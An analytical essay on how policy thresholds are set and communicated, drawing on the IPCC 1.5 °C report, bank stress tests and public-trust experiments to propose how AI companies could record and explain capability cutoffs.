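The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C shows how a target can shape the assessment that is supposed to inform it. Governments chose the target in Paris and at the same meeting asked the IPCC to report on the impacts of 1.5 °C of warming and how to meet the target. Peters (2016), in *Informing policy in accordance with best available science*, urged the panel to resolve basic scientific and political uncertainties instead of fixating on "unachievable mitigation pathways". Governments can reasonably ask what an option would involve, but a report built around one target will produce far more evidence about it than about nearby levels of warming, and readers may take the attention as support for that target.

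In the report's scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5 °C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. These figures depended on the chosen limit, the chosen probability of meeting it and the assumption that cuts would begin almost at once. Newspapers treated 2030 as a deadline, saying in October 2018 headlines that the world had 12 years left to prevent a climate catastrophe. The report did not find that catastrophe would start in 2030, and Myles Allen, one of its authors, later warned campaigners against saying that it would.

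The headline described the target more accurately than the danger. Emissions have not fallen, and the UN now considers it too late to avoid passing 1.5 °C. But warming of 1.6 °C would still do much less harm than 2.5 °C, so it is wrong to conclude from a missed deadline that nothing more can be done. Reports of the original result needed to include its condition in the same sentence: to have a reasonable chance of staying near 1.5 °C, the world would have to cut emissions by about 45% by 2030.

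### The case for a fixed goal

Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016), in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, think the Paris numbers have a firmer basis than critics allow. They point to parts of the climate system that may change abruptly, such as coral reefs and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. Several of these could pass a point of no return within or not far above the Paris range. This is a good reason to aim low, but it doesn't single out 1.5 °C, because each system has its own threshold and nobody knows exactly where these are. Knutti and colleagues found little evidence of one threshold for the whole planet.

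The better defence of the 2 °C limit is that a simple number helps nearly two hundred governments coordinate, whether or not it marks a natural boundary. Knutti and colleagues compare it to a single speed limit on all roads, which drivers can follow without believing that accidents begin at exactly that speed. *2°C* (2011), a working paper from the French policy institute IDDRI, calls the limit a "fully political target" whose implications science can evaluate. It adds that governments could agree on 2 °C partly because it was the vaguest and least binding of the options.

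Victor and Kennel would replace the single limit with several indicators that are closer to what governments and firms can deliver. These would capture more of the problem, but someone would have to justify each new cutoff, as with the EU's extra criteria for AI models.

It is hard to show that the 2 °C goal has worked. Knutti and colleagues judged in 2015 that it had helped focus discussion but had not led to the necessary emissions cuts. Growth in carbon dioxide emissions has since slowed from 1.7% a year to 0.3%, according to Carbon Brief's account of the November figures, but cheaper solar power and electric cars might have caused much of the slowdown without any target.

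Knutti and colleagues also thought that the argument over 1.5 or 2 °C mattered less than it seemed, because the first steps towards either were much the same. People writing an AI risk report can check whether this holds for their own cutoff. If a model would need the same safeguards at a cutoff of 50%, 60% or 70%, they can say so in the report, and critics of the 60% cutoff can focus on other questions.

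## Publishing the scenario, the pass mark and the consequence: bank stress tests

In a bank stress test, one authority both estimates the losses and sets the requirement, whereas in climate policy scientists estimate the damage and governments choose the limit. Each year the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, designs a hypothetical severe recession, projects how much money each large bank would lose in it, and uses the projection to set how much capital the bank must hold. Because it publishes the scenario, the results and the required minimum, critics can usually tell which part of a result they disagree with.

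### The capital ratio

A bank's capital is roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Shareholders own this amount and bear losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors and lenders are in danger. The main measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which divides capital by the bank's assets after weighting each asset for risk. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), a critique of the American test, gives the weights as 0% for US government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans.

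Suppose a bank has $200 billion in corporate loans, $100 billion in mortgages and $50 billion in government bonds. With risk weights of 100%, 50% and 0%, its risk-weighted assets are $250 billion. If it has $32.5 billion of capital, its capital ratio is 13.0%. Accountants can check the loans and the debts, but regulators chose the weights. If the weight for mortgages were 35%, the same bank would have a ratio of 13.8%.

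### From balance sheets to a consequence

The table shows the steps of the latest American test in order, with figures from the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026).

| Step | 2026 test | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance sheets | Combined ratio of 12.8% for 32 banks | Measured, with chosen weights |
| Hypothetical recession | Unemployment at 10%, share prices down 58% | Chosen |
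| Losses | Nearly $708 billion | Modelled |
| Lowest point of the combined ratio | 11.2% | Modelled |
| Required minimum | 4.5% | Chosen |
| Consequence | Normally a new capital requirement for each bank, but frozen until 2027 | Chosen |

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposed rule, describes 21 models that together project each bank's capital over nine quarters. For most loans, the projected loss is the chance of default times the amount owed times the share of it the bank would not recover. If 4% of $100 billion in loans default and the bank loses half of each, it loses $2 billion.

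The models also contain choices. The Federal Reserve assumes a bank keeps the same amount of assets throughout the recession, because it wants banks to keep lending and not "shrink to health". A real bank in trouble would probably cut its lending, so the projection partly reflects what the regulator wants banks to be able to do.

### The buffer formula

Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has turned each bank's result into a "stress capital buffer", which the bank must hold on top of the minimum:

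buffer = the larger of (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends) and 2.5%.

The dividends are those planned for four quarters, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If the hypothetical bank's capital ratio falls from 13.0% to 10.0% and it plans dividends of 0.4%, its buffer is 3.0 + 0.4 = 3.4%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 7.9%, before the surcharges that apply to the eight largest and most connected banks. A bank that entered the recession with 7.9%, lost 3.0 points and paid its dividends would end up at exactly 4.5%.

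The same bank gets a different requirement if the Federal Reserve picks a different recession.

| Recession | Lowest ratio | Buffer | Requirement | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 11.5% | 2.5% (floor) | 7.0% | $17.5 billion |
| Original | 10.0% | 3.4% | 7.9% | $19.75 billion |
| Harsher | 9.0% | 4.4% | 8.9% | $22.25 billion |

The bank is the same in all three rows, and the models could be perfect in each. The extra $2.5 billion in the last row comes entirely from choosing a harsher recession.

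If a bank's actual ratio falls below its requirement, it faces limits on payouts to shareholders and executives' bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. A bank can therefore do well in the test and still face these limits if its capital later falls too low.

After the 2007–09 financial crisis, regulators gave every bank a fixed buffer of 2.5%, and the Federal Reserve kept that number as a floor when it adopted the new formula. The floor matters at present because some banks' projected falls are well below it. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* for 2026 list projected falls of 0.8 points for American Express and 1.4 for Bank of America. Under the formula, Bank of America would get more than the floor only if its planned dividends exceeded 1.1% of its risk-weighted assets. If the formula puts a bank well below the floor,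 a somewhat harsher recession or a somewhat better model doesn't change its requirement.

### Choosing the recession

The Federal Reserve aims for a scenario that resembles American recessions since the Second World War. It chooses a path for unemployment first, then broadly fits the other measures of economic activity to it. Unemployment peaked at 10% in both of the last two scenarios, but much else differed between them.

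| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output | Down 7.8% | Down 4.6% |
| House prices | Down 33% | Down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 30% | Down 39% |
| Share prices | Down 50% | Down 58% |
| Interest rate on 10-year government bonds | Falls to 1.0% | Falls to 2.3% |

Which recession is worse depends on a bank's exposures. A bank that lends mainly to homeowners would probably fare better under the 2026 scenario, and one that lends to office developers would fare better under the 2025 one. A single label such as "severely adverse" therefore leaves out much of what the scenario's designers chose.

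The combined capital ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. The Federal Reserve explains that projected loan losses rose in 2026, but higher projected interest income more than offset the increase. The 2026 test also covered ten more banks than the 2025 test. A smaller fall is therefore weak evidence that banks have become safer.

The Levy Economics Institute argues that the scenario obscures the danger of high interest rates. High rates increase banks' income, which the test captures, but they also lower the market value of bonds and fixed-rate loans, which it captures only partly. Interest rates always fall during the scenario's recession, so the test doesn't measure what would happen if unemployment and interest rates were both high. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after higher rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw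 their money. A more precise model of a recession with falling rates would not have revealed the bank's weakness.

### Where the American pass mark came from

In early 2009, when investors did not trust any large bank's accounts, American regulators tested the 19 largest. Each had to show that at the end of 2010 it would still have common equity of 4% and tier 1 capital (a broader category that includes some preferred shares) of 6%. Ten banks fell short by a total of about $75 billion. They had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury promised to supply it if private investors would not.

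The pass mark has changed several times, with reasons of varying quality.

| Date | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6% tier 1, including 4% common equity | 6% was already the standard for a "well capitalized" bank, and supervisors wanted common equity to make up most of it |
| 2011 | 5% common equity | The Federal Reserve's judgement of what a bank needs to keep operating, based on large banks' past earnings |
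| 2013 rule | 4.5% common equity tier 1 | An international minimum agreed in 2010, which regulators based partly on banks' past losses |
| 2020 | 4.5% plus each bank's own buffer | The bank should still have the minimum after the recession |

The first reason explains why common equity should be more than half of 6%, but 3.5% or 5% would also have satisfied it. The second and third reasons refer to data that others can examine, though someone still had to decide how bad a year the capital should cover. The 5% and 4.5% thresholds aren't comparable because the newer ratio uses a stricter definition of capital, so the lower number isn't necessarily a relaxation. A record of a threshold should therefore include the definition of the measured quantity as well as the number.

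The 2009 "more adverse" scenario was also less extreme than its name suggested. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, but the actual figure was 9.3%. The test is still widely credited with helping to calm the panic. Regulators published estimated losses for each bank and each type of loan, and investors knew where the missing capital would come from. The promise to fill capital shortfalls may have helped calm the panic as much as the accuracy of the projections did.

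### Europe drops the pass mark, Britain keeps a hurdle

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates tests across the EU, used a pass mark of 5% in 2011 and 5.5% in 2014. It dropped the pass mark in 2016, saying that banks had raised a lot of capital since the crisis, so the test no longer had to identify immediate shortages. It now publishes each bank's results, and supervisors use them when deciding how much extra capital to expect from the bank.

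This keeps the measurements and projections public but moves the decision elsewhere. Readers could still identify the weakest bank in 2016, because the Italian lender Monte dei Paschi ended the hypothetical recession with a capital ratio below zero. It announced a plan to raise €5 billion on the day the results were published. Results for banks in the middle of the range are harder to interpret, because two supervisors could respond differently to the same fall in the capital ratio without breaking a published rule.

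The Bank of England publishes the pass mark for its stress tests, called the "hurdle rate". In 2014 this was 4.5% for all eight banks tested, and the Co-operative Bank fell to −2.6% in the test. The Bank of England later added requirements that supervisors set for each bank individually, so the hurdle rate now varies. If a bank falls below it, there is a strong presumption that the bank must strengthen its capital, but staying above it doesn't guarantee approval. In 2014 the regulators judged that Lloyds and the Royal Bank of Scotland had also needed more capital at the end of 2013, although both cleared the hurdle.

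The British approach seems the most useful of the three for AI companies that rely on "holistic" judgement. Outsiders can check results against a published hurdle, and the regulator can still act on evidence that the hurdle misses. The approach would be less reassuring if the regulator could also excuse banks below the hurdle without explaining why.

### How Dexia passed and then needed a rescue

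In July 2011 the EBA published results for 90 banks. Eight were below the 5% pass mark, with a combined shortage of €2.5 billion, and another 16 were between 5% and 6%. Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, had a ratio of 10.4% in the hypothetical recession, more than twice the pass mark, but it needed a rescue in October. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of Dexia's borrowing.

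Dexia financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing. As worries about European governments' debts grew, lenders stopped renewing that borrowing and the bank ran short of cash. The EBA had tested whether banks had enough capital, not whether they could keep borrowing. The test also imposed only small losses on most government bonds, because banks intended to hold them until they were repaid.

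Dexia would have passed even if the pass mark had been 10%. The result "above 5%" was correct for the scenario and models used, but readers took it to mean that the bank was safe. Readers of AI reports can make the same mistake by concluding that a model can't do serious harm of any kind when the company tested only whether it can design a weapon.

In late 2011 the EBA repeated the calculation with a higher threshold of 9% and with government bonds valued at market prices. By December the banks' combined shortage had risen from €2.5 billion to about €115 billion. Some of the increase reflected the worsening crisis, but most of it came from the changes to the threshold and the bond valuation. Reporting either figure alone would have been misleading.

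### Whether investors learned anything

Economists have used event studies to test whether investors learn anything new from stress test results. They estimate how much a bank's shares would normally have moved on the day of publication, given the rest of the market, and subtract that from the actual move to get the abnormal return. For example, if a bank's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market, a 1% market rise would normally come with a 1.5% rise in the shares. If the shares fall 2% instead, the abnormal return is −2% − 1.5% = −3.5%.

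Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, applied this method to the 19 banks tested in 2009. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which ten would need capital, but not how much. Banks whose shortages were larger than expected had worse abnormal returns. Investors therefore learned little from whether a bank passed or failed, and more from the size of its shortage. The estimate of the effect's size is imprecise because the study covers only 19 banks and one announcement.

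A later study by Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, *Evaluating the information in the Federal Reserve stress tests* (2017), covered several years of American tests. It measured the size of abnormal returns regardless of direction, because otherwise a 3% rise on good news for one bank and a 3% fall on bad news for another would average to zero. Share prices moved more than usual and trading increased around the announcements, especially for riskier banks.

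These studies show that investors found the results informative, but not that the results were right, since investors could have reacted just as strongly to a badly designed test. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) reports that, for banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. A test that ranks banks the same way every year may still set sensible requirements, but it gives investors less new information. The paper suggests using more varied scenarios.

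### Should banks see the models in advance?

The Federal Reserve has long published the scenario before running the test, but it kept the full equations secret. Large banks objected that an undisclosed calculation determined how many billions of dollars they had to hold. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would make the process more transparent, and banking groups sued it the same month. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that opaque models produced volatile results. The groups also wanted the public comment period that American agencies normally have to offer before imposing a binding rule.

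The argument for keeping the model's equations secret is that banks would otherwise adjust to them without becoming safer. Suppose two kinds of loan are equally risky, but the model projects losses of 5% on one and 3% on the other. If the hypothetical bank moves $50 billion from the first kind to the second, its projected losses fall by $1 billion and its buffer falls by up to 0.4 points, but its real risk doesn't change. If every bank makes the same move, they will all lose money at the same time when the model turns out to be wrong about the second kind of loan. An AI developer that keeps a training run just below a compute threshold is responding to an incentive similar to the banks'.

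Federal Reserve staff accepted part of this argument even though they recommended disclosure. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, warned of a "model monoculture" and of delays in changing the models while risks built up in areas that the test treated leniently. They thought disclosure had substantial benefits because outside experts could find mistakes, banks could plan ahead, and the public would have more reason to trust that the tests were fair.

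The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, shows the danger of delay. Their regulator wrote the test's details into a published regulation in 2001. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator left the model's parameters unchanged while the mortgage market changed, so the model badly underestimated defaults. The scenario's fall in house prices was also too mild. Both companies were still meeting their capital requirements in the spring of 2008, and the government took them over that September. Publication may not have caused the failure, since a regulator can publish a model and still update it, but a slow rulemaking process makes updating harder.

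In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations and coefficients every year, with its reasons for the modelling decisions and a discussion of alternatives. It would invite comments on each year's scenarios from around October 15 and settle them by February 15. It would also seek comments before any "material" change to a model. Defining "material" required another cutoff, which is a change that could move one bank's projected ratio by 0.20 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.10. For the hypothetical bank, 0.20 points is $500 million. Aiken and colleagues proposed asking the public for alternatives to these numbers, which few AI companies do for their capability thresholds.

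The Federal Reserve settled the 2026 scenarios in February and froze existing buffers until 2027, so the June results had no immediate effect on requirements. It said it froze the buffers so that it could calculate new ones with models that take the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026).

On September 30 the board approved the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against, warned that the rules would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, argued that the tests had become too hollow to set capital requirements. He would instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions,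 which is closer to the European approach.

From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also base each buffer on the average of a bank's two latest tests. It expects this and the other changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. If results vary randomly from year to year, averaging halves the typical change, because each year the average replaces its older result with a new one and so moves by half the difference between them.

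Averaging delays changes in requirements when a change in results is not random. If a bank's projected fall is 2 points for several years and then rises to 4 and stays there, the averaged figure is 3 in the first year and reaches 4 only in the second. The Levy Economics Institute worries that requirements will lag just as a neglected risk begins to appear. Averaging also delays reductions, so it would make requirements slightly stricter at present because projected falls have been shrinking.

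The evidence for secrecy is weaker than its defenders suggest, because the results were already predictable before the Federal Reserve published its equations. But the critics are probably right that full disclosure makes it more important to vary the scenarios. One new rule will help a little by testing banks with large trading businesses against two hypothetical market shocks each year and counting the larger loss. A bank that arranges its trades to do well in one shock may do badly in the other.

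### What AI companies could publish before a test

There is a better reason to keep some details secret in AI testing than in bank stress testing. A developer that has the test questions can train on them, whereas a bank that knows the regulator's equations has to rearrange billions of dollars of loans to exploit them. Evaluators are right to keep their hardest tasks private, and publishing some tasks on weapons would itself be dangerous.

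But this reason applies only to the tasks and answers. In the dispute between the banks and the Federal Reserve, neither side wanted to hide the 4.5% minimum, the formula for the buffer or the limits on dividends. An AI company could likewise announce before testing that it will measure how often novices complete a laboratory procedure with the model's help, and that its cutoff is 40%. It could also say that it will compare the upper end of the interval with the cutoff, and that a model above the cutoff will be available only to vetted laboratories. Announcing this would neither help anyone train a model to pass nor reveal the kind of research evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

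The company should also describe the scenario, since the scenario was the flaw in the Dexia test. For a biological test, the description should cover how skilled the novices are, how long they have and which other tools they can use. If the company tests only lone novices working for a week, it should state in the report that a result below 40% does not show what a trained team could do in six months.

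## Explaining the difference to the public: what experiments show

If an AI company announces its cutoff before a test, experts can check the result against it, but most other people will only read in the news that a model is above or below the cutoff. No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers understand or trust an AI risk report differently when they learn who chose its thresholds and why. The closest evidence comes from studies of pollution limits, job applicants, unemployment figures and a disputed chemical.

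### How people read a line

Companies and regulators often tell residents that pollution is below an official standard. Johnson and Chess surveyed people living within a mile of industrial sites in New Jersey, and perhaps half found such comparisons reassuring (*How Reassuring are Risk Comparisons to Pollution Standards and Emission Limits?*, 2003). In a summary for the state's environment department, Johnson adds that about half doubted the government would set limits properly and thought that economics as well as health influenced those limits (*Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons*, 2003). Many residents therefore already suspected that the limits were partly a policy choice.

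The survey also described a chemical in a source of drinking water. Its level before treatment was just above or just below the standard, and its level after treatment was just below the standard or half of it. People were very concerned in every version, and their level of concern didn't differ significantly between versions. The treated water always met the standard, so the study can't show how people would react if their tap water exceeded it. Johnson and Chess thought trust explained people's attitudes better than knowledge did. People with negative views of industry or government, whom officials might most want to reassure, were the least likely to accept the comparison.

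In another experiment, Johnson had a factory manager compare the factory's risks with other risks. Some versions added, "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." This sentence increased people's trust in the manager and didn't lower their ratings of the comparison, although many experts had expected it to annoy them. People who didn't see the sentence were just as likely to think the manager wanted them to accept the risk, so leaving out the word "acceptable" may do little to make a comparison seem neutral. Johnson advised officials who call a risk acceptable to stress that this is the agency's judgement and that individuals may disagree. This is close to disclosing who chose a threshold, but he didn't test the advice, and most of his experiments used volunteers from groups such as parent-teacher organisations.

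Telling people that a line is arbitrary may not stop it from affecting their judgments. In *Effects of Arbitrarily Placed Category Boundaries on Similarity Judgments*, Rothbart, Davis-Stitt and Hill (1997) showed people the scores of job applicants, divided into "Ideal", "Acceptable" and "Marginal". They moved the boundaries between conditions and told participants that the exact positions were arbitrary. Participants still rated two applicants as more similar when both were in the same category than when a boundary separated them. A third experiment placed film actors on a scale of political liberalism. Participants saw actors far apart within a category as more alike than actors closer together but on opposite sides of a boundary.

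Suppose three AI models score 59%, 61% and 74% on a test with a cutoff of 60%. If the same effect occurs, readers may think the second model is more like the third, although its score is much closer to the first model's. A sentence saying that the company chose 60% might not correct this impression.

Category names can also affect people's judgements. In *Category Boundaries and Category Labels*, Foroni and Rothbart (2011) asked people to compare drawings of bodies arranged from thin to heavy. In the first of three experiments, with 233 students, some participants invented the labels themselves, so the labels couldn't have given them new information. Labels still made drawings in the same category seem more alike and drawings in different categories seem less alike. Labels that participants judged to be stronger had larger effects. "Critical" is probably a stronger label than "level 4", but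 the experiments tested judgements of similarity, not decisions about safety.

Scientific training doesn't reliably protect people from this either. Researchers often call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, is below 0.05, a cutoff set by convention. McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, argue that training built around significance tests may lead researchers to treat evidence as all or nothing. In one of their questions, cancer patients in one group had lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and those in another 7.5. Researchers were asked which patients in the study had lived longer on average. The answer is the first group whatever the p-value, but researchers were much less likely to give it when the p-value was above 0.05.

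According to McShane (2016), the people surveyed included the editorial board of *Psychological Science* and authors from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. McShane and Gal returned to the problem in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017). Massive Science, a popular science site, reports that statisticians made the same kind of mistake as other scientists. Some respondents may have thought the researchers were asking about patients in general and answered that question instead. That would explain part of the result, but it would also show how strongly a familiar cutoff influences which question people answer.

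### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A company could reduce the threshold's influence by reporting the score with its range, but many officials and scientists worry that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. Some participants read only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also read a range, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

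The table gives the combined results as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Compared with a number alone | Adding a range | Adding a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

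If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.15 means that about 54% of the time, a random person who saw only the number would trust it more than a random person who saw the range would. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. For the sentence about uncertainty, the figure is about 65%. Trust in the source hardly changed when people saw a range.

In the experiments, adding only the word "estimated" or "around" didn't make a number seem any less certain, so an AI company that writes "an estimated 62%" has probably not conveyed that the true figure could be 55%. Halving or doubling the width of the range also didn't significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Without further explanation, readers may not notice that a speed-up of "1.5 to 2.8" is much less precise than one of "1.8 to 2.0".

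The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment, and 1,531 answered questions about it. Those who saw the rate given as an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", found the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw 3.9% alone (3.56 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale), but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much. This is good evidence from a real setting, but the range was narrow and these readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them above 5 out of 7. Readers might start with less trust in a company grading its own product.

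A follow-up during the pandemic gave similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding the range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The range had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

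A second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, compared estimates of current deaths with forecasts for the following week. Giving a range didn't significantly reduce trust in either, even though the forecast's range was wide, at 371 to 1,081 deaths a day. This suggests that a company that bases a determination on a forecast, as Anthropic did in November 2026, could publish the forecast's range without losing much trust.

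These averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The newer experiments found that admitting uncertainty caused little average loss of trust, but none found that it increased trust.

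Fuller disclosure can increase trust among sceptics. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, rewrote official messages to include risks, uncertainties, the quality of the evidence and common misunderstandings. In a study of 2,928 unvaccinated British adults, participants overall trusted the balanced text about COVID-19 vaccines roughly as much as the persuasive original, and those who doubted that the vaccines were safe and effective trusted it more. The most enthusiastic 14% trusted the original slightly more.

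In a second study, on nuclear power, readers trusted the balanced text more, but those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more strongly. A company that wants public approval for releasing a model may have a reason to publish the persuasive version, even though readers trust it less. The messages differed in several ways, so the studies can't show which addition caused the effects, and none of the additions concerned who had chosen a threshold.

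### Whether disclosing values costs trust

A range describes uncertainty in a measurement, but the reason for a threshold also involves values, such as how much a company is willing to slow down to avoid a disaster. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when a scientist discloses such values. Its example was bisphenol A, a chemical for which European and German authorities later proposed limits a thousandfold apart.

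In the first experiment, 494 Americans saw the last slide of a talk by a fictional scientist, who concluded that the chemical did or did not cause harm. The scientist named economic growth as a priority, named public health as one, or mentioned no values. Naming growth lowered trust by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale, and naming health lowered it by 0.46. The conclusion had a larger effect, with people trusting a scientist who found harm 1.33 points more than one who didn't.

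The effect of disclosing values on trust depended on the reader's priorities and on whether the conclusion suited the scientist's priorities. The table shows the change in trust compared with a scientist who mentioned no values, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reader favours | Scientist favours | Scientist finds no harm | Scientist finds harm |
|---|---|---|---|
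| Growth | Growth | −1.01 (−1.99 to −0.03) | +0.10 (−0.53 to 0.73) |
| Growth | Health | −0.47 (−1.37 to 0.43) | −0.42 (−1.05 to 0.21) |
| Health | Growth | −1.64 (−2.23 to −1.05) | −0.67 (−1.24 to −0.10) |
| Health | Health | −0.19 (−0.82 to 0.44) | −0.92 (−1.51 to −0.33) |

Trust fell most when readers who favoured health saw a scientist who favoured growth and found no harm. Trust also fell when the scientist shared these readers' preference for health and found harm, perhaps because they suspected that he had found what he wanted to find. Elliott and colleagues count the second row as no effect because neither result is statistically significant. But its intervals are wide enough to include a drop of a full point, so it is safer to call these results inconclusive.

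In the second experiment, with 482 people, the scientist recommended stronger or weaker regulation. Trust fell by 1.05 points when the scientist stated a priority for growth. It fell by 0.27 points when the priority was health, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Readers who shared the scientist's priority showed no clear loss of trust. These findings weakly support disclosing values alongside the choice of a threshold and keeping them separate from the test score. The support is weak because the two experiments used separate online samples that were younger and more liberal than the American public, and some subgroups had fewer than 100 people.

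In 2022, Hicks and Lobato repeated the first experiment with a larger sample. They again found more trust in a scientist who reported harm, but no clear general penalty for disclosing values. The original penalty may therefore depend on which values a scientist discloses, or may have been partly due to chance.

Neither study tested quite what an AI company would disclose. The fictional scientist stated a general priority without saying whether it had changed the conclusion. A company would explain how its priority affected the cutoff, as in "We set the cutoff at 60% because we would rather restrict a harmless model than release a dangerous one," and readers might react differently to that. The experiments also compared disclosure with silence, but a company that stays silent risks having a journalist or reviewer disclose its choice later.

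### What this means for AI reports

A model just below a cutoff could give readers false reassurance, because the difference between it and a model just above the cutoff may look larger than it is. The New Jersey results suggest that false reassurance is most likely among people who already trust the company or the regulator. Others may ignore both the threshold and any useful information in the measurement.

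There is less evidence that a model just above a cutoff would unduly alarm readers. The category experiments make this plausible, but they measured similarity rather than fear. A strong label such as "Critical" might increase the alarm. Explaining the safeguards might reduce it, since Johnson found that people cared far more about what was being done to protect them than about the size of the risk. A news release could therefore give the score, its range, the cutoff and the safeguards together, and name whoever chose the cutoff.

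None of these experiments tested what happens when an organisation presents a threshold as a finding and later changes it. Readers who believed that science had set the threshold could reasonably conclude that the science was wrong or that the organisation had distorted it. They may be quick to suspect distortion. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports a February 2023 survey in which 70% of American adults thought scientists would be more likely to withhold than to publish a result that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. Saying early on that the threshold is a choice and will be reviewed should make a later change less surprising, but that is an inference.

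Criticism may also do less damage if the company has already answered it. Johnson asked people to act as jurors in a lawsuit over asbestos in a school. Comparing the asbestos with everyday risks made them judge the risk lower, but criticism from an opposing expert reversed this effect. The reversal weakened or disappeared when the first expert had already answered the criticism. An AI company could publish the best argument for a stricter cutoff along with its reasons for rejecting it. The same technique could also protect a bad comparison, so its success with readers is no evidence that a cutoff is sound.

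An explanation should be judged by whether readers can afterwards say what the company measured, what it chose, and whether another cutoff would change the result. Maximising trust is the wrong goal, because readers who learn that a company has no reason for its cutoff ought to trust the cutoff less.

An experiment could test how explaining a cutoff affects public trust. Four groups would read about the same result, in which a model scored 62%, with a range of 55% to 69%, against a cutoff of 60%. The first group would read only that the model was above the cutoff. The second would also see the numbers, the third would also learn that the company had chosen the cutoff, and the fourth would read the reason as well. Half of each group could then learn that the company had raised the cutoff to 70%, which would show whether the earlier explanation had protected trust.

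The experiment would need to be large. Each group would need about 16/d<sup>2</sup> people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 0.05 level. Detecting an effect as small as that of a numerical range (d = 0.15) would take about 700 people per group, or 2,800 across four groups. Comparing the halves that learned of the change would take twice as many. That is well within the size of the pandemic surveys, and an AI company could pay for the experiment without controlling the results.

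## Writing and checking a threshold record

A company can explain its cutoff to the public only if someone wrote down where it came from. The best time to do this is before the test, when the people who chose the cutoff still remember their reasons and don't yet know whether the model will pass.

No published template appears to cover everything a reader would need, so the form below combines several sources. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a three-page template for reporting chemical and biological tests. It covers the method, the number of runs, the uncertainty, the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the company chose those scores before or after the test. It does not cover who chose the scores or what those people stood to gain. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in draft policy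 for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. It has several tiers of thresholds and an update process, but it is a template for a whole policy, not for the history of one cutoff. The form's field for earlier versions comes from risk registers, the lists organisations keep of risks they have identified. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that these registers include assumptions, methods and changes over time.

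| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Quantity and method | What the test measures, how, and against which baseline |
| Value and uncertainty | The result, its interval, and what the interval leaves out |
| Cutoff | The number or wording, in the same units as the value |
| Setter | Who chose the cutoff, when, and what they gain or lose from the result |
| Reasons | Why this level, and which alternatives the setters rejected |
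| Decision rule | Which figure decides, and how missing evidence counts |
| Consequence | What the company will do on each side of the cutoff |
| Earlier versions | Previous cutoffs, baselines and rules, with dates and reasons for each change |
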